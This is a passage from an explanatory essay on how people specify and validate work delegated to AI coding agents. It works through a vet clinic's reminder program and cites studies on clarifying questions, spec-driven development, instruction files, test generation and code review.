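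The rule tells the agent to ask about only some decisions. Suppose the day-long task leaves 50 decisions open. Five are doubtful, with a 20% chance of a mistake each, and the other 45 have a 0.5% chance each. If the agent asks nothing, it gets everything right 26% of the time, and the expected cost of redoing the work at the first check is 0.74 × $168, or about $124. If it asks about the five doubtful decisions, the questions cost $10 and the expected cost of redoing the work falls to $34, for a total of $44. If it asks about all 50, it never has to redo anything, but the questions cost $100 and take more than an hour and a half of the manager's time.

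The saving depends on knowing which five decisions are doubtful. An agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 20% will compare the $2 cost of asking with an expected loss of $1.68, and go ahead without asking. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap makes no estimate at all. The results on whether agents notice gaps suggest that the rule usually fails this way. Writing several programs to see where they differ only partly fixes this, since they may all share a misreading.

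The agent may also misjudge *R*, because it can't tell from a prompt whether the manager will read the result tonight or let it send texts to 60 clients. She can easily add that information, and "this goes live tomorrow" may do more to prompt the right questions than a general instruction to ask.

### Questions the client can't answer

Even a perfect question can only get an answer that the other person is able to give. The manager can answer a question about dead animals immediately. An agent may even have an advantage over a novice analyst with questions like this, since it has read about many booking systems and can mention cases the manager hasn't thought of.

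The receptionist, by contrast, can't state her rule for booking twenty minutes for some animals, however good the question is. And if the agent asks the manager whether each household has its own phone number, the manager will probably say yes. The receptionist knows that's wrong, but she isn't part of the conversation. A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer in one respect, because it gives the agent a reason to treat the assumption as settled.

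Users sometimes can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't yet decided what they want. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al.) classifies users who redirect their goals partway through as "mind changers". They account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8.0% of the others. If a user changes her mind because she has seen the first result, asking more at the start would not have helped.

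The experiments leave all of this out, because the simulated users knew the full answer. In *Ambig-SWE* the user could name the files that needed changing, which few real clients could do. In *ICAE-Bench* the user could supply every omitted point if the agent asked a suitable question. Neither simulated user got tired, misremembered or contradicted a colleague. *ClarEval* (2026) tells a model to make tasks so incomplete that nobody could write the code correctly without asking, and then instructs the agent to ask whenever details are missing. Scores from such tests probably overstate how much questions would help with real clients.

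However, a simulated user is less helpful than a real one in that it returns only information that matches the question. If Ferrari had put his question about file formats to a program that looks up prepared answers, it would have replied ".jpg" or said it had no information, and he would not have learned about the art historian's paper photographs.

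## Is a fuller specification, written before the work starts, better?

If questions recover only part of what a request leaves out, the clinic's manager could try to write everything down before the agent starts. Software engineers argued about whether that is possible or worth the trouble long before AI could write code.

### The old dispute

The usual reasons for writing requirements first are that a sentence is easier to change than a program, several people can read a specification before anyone builds on it, and a tester can later compare the program with it. Many textbooks trace this approach to a 1970 paper by Winston Royce, which includes a diagram of requirements, design, coding and testing as successive steps. But Royce thought that going through the steps only once was risky, and he advised teams doing something new to build a pilot version first.

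In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that nobody can complete a specification before implementation begins. One reason is that the available technology may force the specification to change. A specification may let a list grow forever, but if the programmer stores the list in a fixed block of memory, the specification must now include a maximum length. Another reason is that implementation gives people ideas. If the programmer of a text editor uses an existing search routine that happens to accept wildcards, the client may decide that she wants them.

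Their main example was a machine that sorts packages. A station reads each package's destination, and switches direct the package as it slides down pipes towards a bin. The obvious requirement is that every package ends up in the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and when one catches up with another, the machine can't move the switch between them. Somebody has to decide what should happen to a package that goes the wrong way, and that question only comes up once one thinks about how the machine works. The clinic could run into a similar problem if it asks for "one message per household" and the program has to fit four dogs' appointments into a text of 160 characters.

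Brooks argued for prototypes mainly because he thought clients had to try some versions before they knew what they wanted. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), by Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt, compared seven teams that built the same small product. Four wrote specifications first and three built prototypes first. The prototyping teams needed about 45% less effort and produced about 40% less code, and the programs performed about equally well. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but somewhat weaker in functionality and robustness. The specifying teams had more coherent designs, and their software was easier to integrate. With so few teams, one unusually good programmer could have shifted the averages, but the pattern is what one would expect, because people who try a prototype are more likely to notice an awkward screen than a rare error.

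### Two ways of working with an agent

Spec-driven development starts with a written specification, whereas vibe coding starts with a prototype and often stops there. The name is older than coding agents. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ostroff and colleagues used "agile specification-driven development" in 2004 for a method that combined tests with precise contracts between parts of a program. The new element is that an agent writes the code from the specification.

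Many people work somewhere between the two. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists five styles, ranging from leaving everything to the agent, through conversation, to starting with a plan or a set of tests. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on using vibe coding for systems with strict access rules, cites research in which fast conversational work led to fragile designs when developers had not stated the constraints. People outside software are also taking up vibe coding. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) cites a review that found clinicians already building their own tools for clinical and administrative tasks. A clinician who builds a tool for herself can judge it by using it, much as the clinic's manager can, but she may never have heard of a specification.

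Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon launched in 2025, offers both ways of working. In a "vibe" session, the user chats and the agent changes the code. In a "spec" session, the agent produces three documents first. If the manager types "Send clients reminders of their appointments", the steps are as follows:

1. *Requirements*: the agent expands her sentence into short stories about what each kind of user wants and why. Under each story it lists conditions the program must meet. The manager reads them, asks for changes and approves them.
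2. *Design*: the agent studies any existing code and describes the parts of the program, the data it stores, and how it handles errors. Somebody has to approve this document too, and the manager probably isn't the right person.
3. *Tasks*: the agent turns the design into a numbered checklist. Each task refers to the requirements it serves.
4. *Code*: the agent works through the checklist, and a person can review the changes after each task.

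GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source set of templates and commands for several agents, follows much the same order. It starts with a page of principles for the whole project, and its template includes an instruction for the agent to mark points that need clarification instead of guessing.

In both tools, the AI writes most of the specification. One sentence from the manager may become ten pages, but anything in them about the clinic that didn't come from her or the files is the agent's guess. The guesses can still be useful, because they are easier to catch in a readable sentence than in code. If the requirements include a charge for cancellations with less than 48 hours' notice, the manager can correct the number to 24 before any code exists. But she has to read the document closely enough to notice the error, and the document will cover the dead animals only if the agent thought of them.

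### EARS

Kiro writes its conditions in a notation called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published it in 2009, after rewriting airworthiness regulations for a jet engine's control system. EARS uses ordinary English but limits it to a few sentence patterns, each with its own opening word.

Suppose the manager has written "Remind clients in good time, without pestering anyone." The table shows what her request might become.

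| Pattern | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | The *system* shall *do something* | The program shall send each phone number at most one reminder a day. |
| Event | When *something happens*, the *system* shall… | When it is 10:00 two calendar days before a day with appointments, the program shall text each client's number a list of that number's appointments. |
| State | While *something is the case*, the *system* shall… | While the client file records an animal as dead, the program shall leave that animal out of all reminders. |
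| Optional feature | Where *a feature is present*, the *system* shall… | Where the clinic has more than one branch, the program shall include the branch's address. |
| Problem | If *something goes wrong*, then the *system* shall… | If the phone network rejects a text, then the program shall add the client to the receptionist's call list. |

Writers can combine the patterns, as in "While the clinic is closed for a holiday, when a client replies to a reminder, the program shall…"

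The EARS patterns force the writer to make decisions. An event sentence needs a trigger, so the writer can't just say "in good time", and the word "calendar" settles whether Monday's reminders go out on Saturday or Thursday. The "If" pattern also prompts the writer to ask what could go wrong. But EARS would not have produced the sentence about dead animals if nobody had thought of them. The sentence about phone numbers follows its pattern correctly and still relies on the clinic having the right number for everyone.

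It is unclear how much the grammar helps an AI. EARS removes several requirement smells, such as weak verbs and the passive voice, but syntactic smells did little harm in the experiments with AI. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models the same rules as a formatted list, plain text, flowing prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. EARS probably helps most when a person is writing or checking the sentences.

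### 1,597 lines or 193

Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM have some data on whether agents build better programs from longer specifications. They asked several AI tools to build a program that converts database scripts from Oracle's dialect to that of PostgreSQL, a free database system. Each tool wrote its own specification. Kiro's ran to about 1,597 lines and Google Gemini's to about 193. The researchers then had Kiro, Gemini and GitHub Copilot each build the converter from each of these two specifications, and tested the resulting programs on 1,802 scripts with known translations.

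The table shows the percentage of converted scripts that were valid SQL (the language of such databases) and how closely their structure matched the known translation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Tool that built the converter | Valid scripts, long specification (%) | Valid scripts, short specification (%) | Structural match, long | Structural match, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7 | 43.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
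| Gemini | 0 | 45.5 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Copilot | 43.4 | 63.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The short specification did better in five of the six comparisons, and even Kiro did better with Gemini's specification than with its own. So more lines don't reliably produce better code, but this doesn't show that short specifications are better, because there was only one of each and they differed in author and style as well as length. When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's long specification in its own way, the share of valid scripts rose from 0 to 43.6%, so the long text must have contained much of what Gemini needed. The same step lowered Copilot's share from 43.4% to 14.1%. Condensing the long specification left Copilot's share of valid scripts about the same but lowered the structural match from 0.55 to 0.24, which suggests that some of the detail was useful.

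The results also vary for reasons unrelated to the specification. After the researchers adjusted Kiro's set-up, 57.8% of its converter's scripts were valid, a larger gain than it got from the short specification. They repeated only one of the exchanges, in which Gemini used Kiro's text. Both runs produced almost no valid scripts, but the converter's word-by-word similarity to the correct translations was 0.68 in one and 0.035 in the other.

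Database conversion is also an unusual test of specifications, because the old scripts already show what the new ones must do, whereas a clinic that wants a new reminder program has no existing program to copy.

### Instruction files

Many projects give agents a standing specification in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. It typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file, and AI companies recommend using one.

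Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They gave four agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked without a file, with an AI-generated file, and, in the 12 projects, with the developers' file.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The 2.4% gain had a p-value of 0.21, so the true effect could be anything from zero to a gain of roughly 6%. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The length of a file made no significant difference.

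The agents did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the project overviews didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, presumably because agents can search a project themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to things the agent can't learn elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

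The experiment's design made it hard for instruction files to show a benefit. Many of the original task descriptions from the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI rewrite them in detail, with a section for the specification, which left less for a file to add. The researchers also measured success with automated tests, which check what the code does but mostly don't check whether it follows the project's conventions. When METR had maintainers review AI-written code, they rejected some code that had passed the tests, and one reason was that it didn't follow conventions. Instruction files might help AI follow them, but this experiment couldn't show that.

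A smaller study found a similar result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with no context file, with the whole file in every session, or with notes to consult as needed. Claude solved 53 to 56% of its attempts in every condition, and Codex solved 53 to 59%. Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill in those cases. For example, one agent built an optimisation correctly except for a bug that no instruction file would have prevented. But the study was far too small to detect modest effects. By Khatri's simulation, it would miss even a 30-point difference 43% of the time.

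One sentence in one file, a warning that running all the tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to make a difference. Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the notes. It finished about a quarter sooner with either one. This involved only five tasks, and Codex did not speed up. Still, an agent can otherwise learn this kind of fact only by waiting 20 minutes. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made agents faster, though it did not test whether their code was correct.

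### How many conditions at once?

Longer specifications contain more conditions, and models miss more of them as the number grows. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, from 2025, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords. The best model included 68% of the 500. In 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that a rerun with newer models found the improvement described in its title. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems and has no obvious reason to flatter the models, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to current models.

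Eliav's test from July 2026 looks much less favourable. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, received between 10 and 160 rules for a single answer, such as word counts, required and forbidden words, or an exact opening. With 80 or more rules, no answer from any model met every rule. The results need not conflict, because the two tests measure different things, and a model can follow nearly every rule yet almost never produce an answer without a mistake. If a model follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, and misses are independent, it gets all 80 right in 45% of its answers. At 95% per rule, that falls to less than 2%.

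How often a model follows a rule also depends on the kind of rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed six rules about code, given one at a time. It always indented the code correctly, added a licence notice and described each function. It kept lines within the maximum length in 87% of cases and obeyed a rule about the length of variable names in 79%. If misses are independent, these rates mean it would follow all six at once only 68% of the time, even if adding rules didn't make it less likely to follow each one.

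Real instructions are messier than lists of keywords. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from actual agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 conditions each. Models generally did worse when instructions were longer or had more conditions. According to Kutomanov's overview of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. Kutomanov also found that GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle at most 37 or 38 word-replacement rules at once while applying them correctly 95% of the time.

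These tests are harder in one way than building from a specification, because the model has a single attempt at an answer that must follow all the rules. A coding agent can implement one requirement, run a test and go on to the next. Kiro's checklist makes use of this by linking each task to the requirements it serves, and *AGENTIF* suggests splitting up work for the same reason. A specification of 200 requirements may therefore be manageable if only five matter for each task.

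Rules that apply to every line of code can't be split up like this, so it is better to keep them few or, where possible, have another program enforce them. A team that cares about line length can run an automatic formatter, which applies the limit consistently, and delete the rule from the instructions.

### Teaching people to state requirements

In the experiments so far, researchers varied the text, but Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tried to train people to write it better. They randomly assigned 30 people with little or no background in language technology to two kinds of training, 15 to each. Before and after the training, the participants wrote prompts to reproduce small applications, including a customised version of tic-tac-toe and a travel adviser. They had to work out what each prompt should ask for by playing the game or reading sample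 conversations with the adviser.

One group spent 40 minutes using a program that taught them to state requirements. They described a version of Tetris, and a chatbot pointed out what they had missed or got wrong, for instance by asking what was at the top of the board. If someone wrote only "Use keys to move pieces", the program could show a game in which the pieces also moved upwards. The other group watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT.

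Each prompt's score was the average of two percentages, the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of the application's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed it. The group with requirements training improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 points. With a newer model, o3-mini, the gains were 23 and 2 points, so a better model didn't make the training less useful.

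Half of the score measured exactly what the training had taught. The share of requirements stated correctly rose by 25.4 points. The quality of the resulting applications, which matters more to someone who only wants a working application, rose by 12.7. The trained group also spent longer on its prompts after the training, 19 minutes against 14, so some of its advantage may have come from extra effort.

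The improvement came from leaving out fewer requirements. Participants with requirements training missed 3.2 on average after the training, down from 5.6, though they made slightly more mistakes in the requirements they did state, 0.7 instead of 0.5. Ma and colleagues also ran everyone's prompts through a tool that improves prompts automatically. The tool often added a message for tied games, which most people would want. But 51 prompts lacked the instruction to cross out the winning cells, an unusual feature of this version of the game, and the tool added it to none of them. Even with the tool's help, the group trained on ordinary prompting gained only 7.3 points.

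Stating a requirement did not guarantee the feature either. GPT-4o sometimes wrote the game Connect4 as plain text and sometimes with graphics. The text versions always announced whose turn it was, even when the prompt hadn't asked for it. Of the six participants who asked for this and got a version with graphics, only one got the announcement.

The study's biggest limitation is that participants had the finished application in front of them and had to notice and describe its features. The clinic's manager has nothing to copy, and her hardest requirements are tacit. The training may help her write down more of what she already has in mind, but the experiment doesn't show that it would make her think to cover animals that have died. The trained participants still averaged only 41%, and the best of them reached 63%.

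### Which tasks suit which approach

No trial so far seems to have directly compared writing a fuller specification first with specifying the work in conversation. Such a trial would have similar people do the same tasks with the same agent, half in conversation and half from a specification they had reviewed first. It would measure the time people spent and count the failures, including those that appeared weeks later. One may come soon, since *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, cites several papers on spec-driven development from 2026 alone, including a report on introducing it in a project-based course. For now, the answer has to come from evidence about parts of the question.

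In Laban and colleagues' experiment, models did much worse when the conditions of a task arrived one at a time, which favours writing them down first. Every correction in a vibe-coding session is a condition that arrives late. In *ICAE-Bench*, most models also did better with an orderly requirements document than with the same information attached to a short request as a list of answers. But the instruction files show that text adds little when the agent could have found or guessed what it contains. The developers' own files did significantly better than generated ones in the same projects, perhaps because the developers knew things that weren't in the code.

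Whether a fuller specification is better also depends on how much a misunderstanding would cost. In the invented example of late discovery, a misunderstanding in the day-long task costs $168 if the manager finds it at the first check. If she spends an hour reading and correcting a specification, at a dollar a minute, the $60 is worth spending only if it lowers the chance of such a misunderstanding by more than about 36 percentage points. For the ten-minute task, the same discovery costs $6, so an hour of reading would always cost more than it saved.

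A prototype of the whole reminder program would cost $48 for the agent plus perhaps 20 minutes of the manager's time to try it, or $68 in total, which is close to the $60 for reading the specification. In Brooks's time, a prototype took a team weeks. The manager can now use either or both, depending on what she is unsure of. Reading the specification is a better way to catch a wrong number of hours for the cancellation fee, because in a prototype she would have to cancel an appointment at just the right moment to notice it. Trying the prototype is a better way to catch a reminder that confuses clients, because the problem is obvious on a phone and she could easily overlook it in the specification.

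Writing the specification first therefore makes most sense when the requirements already exist somewhere the agent can't see, as with the data protection law that covers the clinic's phone numbers or the rules of a billing system the program must connect to. It also makes sense when several people have to agree. If the manager and the receptionist both read the specification, their conflict over cancellations will come out sooner than if only the manager tries the program. The case is stronger still if the result takes effect before anyone checks it, as when the program texts 60 clients overnight.

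Swartout and Balzer's argument is more convincing for games, web pages and personal tools, where the person who asks is also the user and can tell by looking whether the result is right. It also holds for anything so new that building it will raise questions nobody could have listed beforehand. Discoveries during the work may be less common than the slogan "I'll know it when I see it" implies. In the *SWE-chat* logs, few users changed their goals partway, though the logs would not include someone who changed her mind a week later.

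Many tasks contain some of each. For the reminder program, the manager could have an agent build a rough version in an afternoon. She could then try it with the receptionist, using invented clients, and write down what they learned. After that, she could throw the program away and give the list to an agent in a new session, which would start with all the conditions but without the earlier mistakes. Royce recommended roughly this in 1970, when few clients could afford to build everything twice.

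## How can a person tell that the result is what they wanted?

Suppose the agent finishes the clinic's reminder program and reports that every test has passed. The tests verify the program, but nobody has validated it by checking that it meets the clinic's needs. The agent can't validate it alone, because only the manager, the receptionist and the clients know what would satisfy them.

### A misreading that passes its tests

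The clinic wants to vaccinate animals while they are in for something else. The manager has two lists of phone numbers, one for animals with an appointment next week and one for animals due for a vaccination. Each list has one line per animal. She asks the agent for "the numbers that are on both lists" so that the receptionist can call them. She wants each number once, but the agent keeps the repeats, so the number of a family with two dogs on both lists appears twice. Lahiri (2026) uses nearly the same request in *Intent Formalization* to show how a program can look right and still differ from what the user meant.

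The agent then writes three tests, shown here with one-digit phone numbers.

| Appointments | Vaccinations due | Result the test requires | Result the manager wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | none |

The program passes all three tests. The first and third would pass under either reading, so they can't expose the misunderstanding. The second depends on the reading, but the agent based the expected result on its own mistake. If another agent later corrects the program to list each number once, the second test will fail, and that agent may change the program back.

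### Do a model's tests repeat its mistakes?

Tests often pass under either reading of an ambiguous requirement. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) took 40 small programming tasks, left one point undecided in each, and built two programs per task that differed only on that point. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that one program passed and the other failed. Asking a model to review the finished work hardly helped. Only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned the undecided point when the model saw the requirement, the tests and the code. All 30 mentioned it when the model saw only the requirement, but the reviews listed a median of seven points, most of them about something else.

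Tests can also contain the same errors as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve short Python tasks and kept only faulty programs whose faults were hard to find. Tests that the models then wrote in a conversation already containing the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation containing only the task description caught 25%. Models that saw both the description and the code did about as badly as models that saw only the code, so the models that saw both seem to have relied mainly on the code.

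Line coverage and the number of tests did not show how well the tests caught faults. In the conversations that contained the faulty code, the tests ran 95 to 99% of the lines on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught fewer faults with the 7,789 tests it wrote when it had the code and instructions to check its own work than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

Having the tests written in a new conversation, from the request alone, takes little effort and seems worthwhile. But such tests still missed three quarters of these difficult faults, and the method probably works better for slips in the code than for misreadings of the request. If the request is ambiguous, the same model may well misread it the same way in the new conversation, as models often do in repeated runs.

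### What the older remedies catch

Requirements engineers have several ways to bring the client's knowledge into the check. Each catches a different kind of mistake:

| Remedy | How it works | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Several people read the requirements before anyone builds | The 12 hours that should be 24, or two sentences that conflict | Often, whatever the text leaves out, such as the animals that have died |
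| Acceptance tests | The client and the builder agree beforehand what the result must pass | Any departure from what they agreed | Cases that neither of them thought of |
| Concrete examples | The client gives an input and the result she expects | A wrong reading, if the example gives a different result under it | The general rule, which the builder must infer |
| Prototype | Users try a rough version | A confusing message, or a wish they discover on seeing it | Rare events, and harm that takes weeks to appear |

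The remedies overlap, since an acceptance test is often a concrete example turned into an automatic check. Such a test should cover only what the client cares about, unlike the benchmark tests that rejected programs for not using a function name nobody had requested.

An example works as a requirement only if it rules out wrong readings. Suppose the manager writes that a client who cancels three hours ahead pays the fee and a client who cancels three days ahead doesn't. Both examples fit the clinic's 24-hour rule, but they also fit a 12-hour or a 48-hour rule. A cancellation 18 hours ahead would expose the 12-hour error, and one 36 hours ahead would expose the 48-hour error. People rarely choose such cases because typical examples come to mind first.

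Mitsui's method looks for the revealing cases automatically. A model lists the points that a request leaves open, writes two throwaway programs that differ on one of them, and proposes an input. The method keeps the input only if the two programs give different results. The person then picks the result she wants, which becomes a test. With each of two models, the method found a suitable input for 92.5% of the 40 undecided points. The tests captured the intended decision for 85% with one model and 90% with the other. But these were small tasks, each with one point deliberately left open, whereas the request for the reminder program might leave 50 decisions open.

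### Approving a test instead of reading the code

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of a related method with people. Their tool, TiCoder, generates several programs and several tests for one request. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether the test matches what she wants. It then discards the programs that contradict her answer. For the phone numbers, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The manager would say no, and TiCoder would discard every program that kept the repeats.

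Fifteen programmers, nine of them from universities, each did three short tasks with three versions of an AI assistant. For each task they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. One version only showed the suggestions. Another first asked them to approve or reject two tests, and the third asked them to fill in the expected results of the tests.

| | No tests | Approve or reject | Fill in results |
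|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (%) | 40 | 84 | 64 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the drop in mental load with either kind of test. The differences in time were not significant. Rejected programs disappeared, so people who judged the tests correctly had only three or four left to choose from. Having fewer choices can't alone explain the gain, because a random pick from three is right a third of the time.

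The programmers were less reliable when they had to work out a result themselves. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half of the programmers who had to fill in the result wrote 3 instead of 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 already filled in accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a proposed answer of 3, and the tool would then have thrown away the correct program.

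The researchers also ran TiCoder on two larger collections of tasks, using the correct solution in place of a user to approve or reject tests. After one test, GPT-4's success rate on the MBPP tasks rose from 67% to 82%. Four more tests added only two points. The paper's summary reports an average gain of about 46 points with five tests and corrected results, but the 14 gains in its results table average about 33.5 points. The results also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the simulated user never makes a mistake.

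Putting examples in the request also helped. GPT-4 solved 78% of the MBPP tasks with one test in the prompt and 81% with all of them. The other 19% of programs failed even though the prompt included every test, so somebody still has to run the tests.

### Conditions that a program can check

An example covers one case, while a general condition can cover every case. Lahiri wants AI to translate informal requests into conditions that a program can check, ranging from single tests to logical formulas that another program can prove true for every possible input. Lahiri cites an experiment in which conditions written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

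The condition can also be wrong. For the task of finding the elements that two lists share, GPT-4 wrote a formula that required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers rated the formula as strong, but a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. The formula also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result. An automatic check exposed the gap by altering correct results and measuring how many of the wrong versions the condition rejected.

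This check needs some correct results to start from, and only a person can confirm those. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), no program can check whether a formula matches what the user meant, because only the user knows that. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) recommends conditions that read almost like ordinary language, so that someone who can't program can check them. The manager who couldn't judge GPT-4's formula could probably judge the condition "every number that is on both lists appears exactly once".

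### Who still reads the code?

These methods matter more if nobody reads the code closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had more than tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84% of changes, up from 19%.

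The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses many defects. A program that calls some families twice could run for a year without anyone undoing it. The company also gave developers unlimited AI tools, so most other companies have probably changed more slowly.

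*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 77.8% of 239 survey respondents had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with agents, and 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, a check that can't reveal a requirement nobody wrote down.

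Some reviewers now pay more attention to what a change is for. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, though only a few hundred answered each question about how reviewing had changed. Of those who answered, 56% said they spent more effort than before checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Developers had also become less able to explain their own changes. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting it.

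There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers notice a missed requirement. The closest evidence is from the TiCoder study, where programmers without tests judged correctly only 40% of the time, even though they had just a one-sentence task and a few short programs to review. A realistic experiment would leave one requirement out of an agent's change of hundreds of lines and count how many reviewers noticed.

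*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people reviewing agents' code rubber-stamp it, and that an independent agent should review it instead, calling on a person only when it is unsure or the change is risky. That may work for coding errors. But a reviewing agent that shares a misreading with the agent that wrote the code has no reason to be unsure, and Mitsui's model reviewers rarely noticed the undecided point in finished work. People with only a few minutes for each change would probably do better to judge three or four revealing examples than to skim all the code.

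### Work without tests

Most of this evidence comes from software, and checking a report, an analysis or a plan is harder because its main claims can't be tested by running them. Suppose the manager asks an agent what missed appointments cost the clinic last year. The agent multiplies 200 missed appointments by an average fee of $60 and reports $12,000. But other clients filled 120 of those gaps, so the clinic lost only 80 fees, or $4,800. The agent's arithmetic is correct and its figures match the records, so another agent could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The manager might then pay someone $10,000 a year to phone clients with reminders, which would cost more than the clinic could recover.

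An acceptance example would have helped. She could have told the agent that the answer should be $120 for a week she remembered, when five clients missed their appointments and others filled three of the gaps. Many analyses have a small case like this whose answer somebody already knows.

A plan for opening a clinic's second branch has no such case. Its results appear months later, and the manager will never see how a different plan would have turned out. Reading the plan carefully may take nearly as long as writing it, and smooth prose can hide a weak step. An agent can check that the dates and costs add up, but someone who knows the clinic has to judge whether the plan suits it. The manager could first ask for a one-page outline as a prototype and go through it with the receptionist, who may know that the proposed opening day is the busiest of the week.
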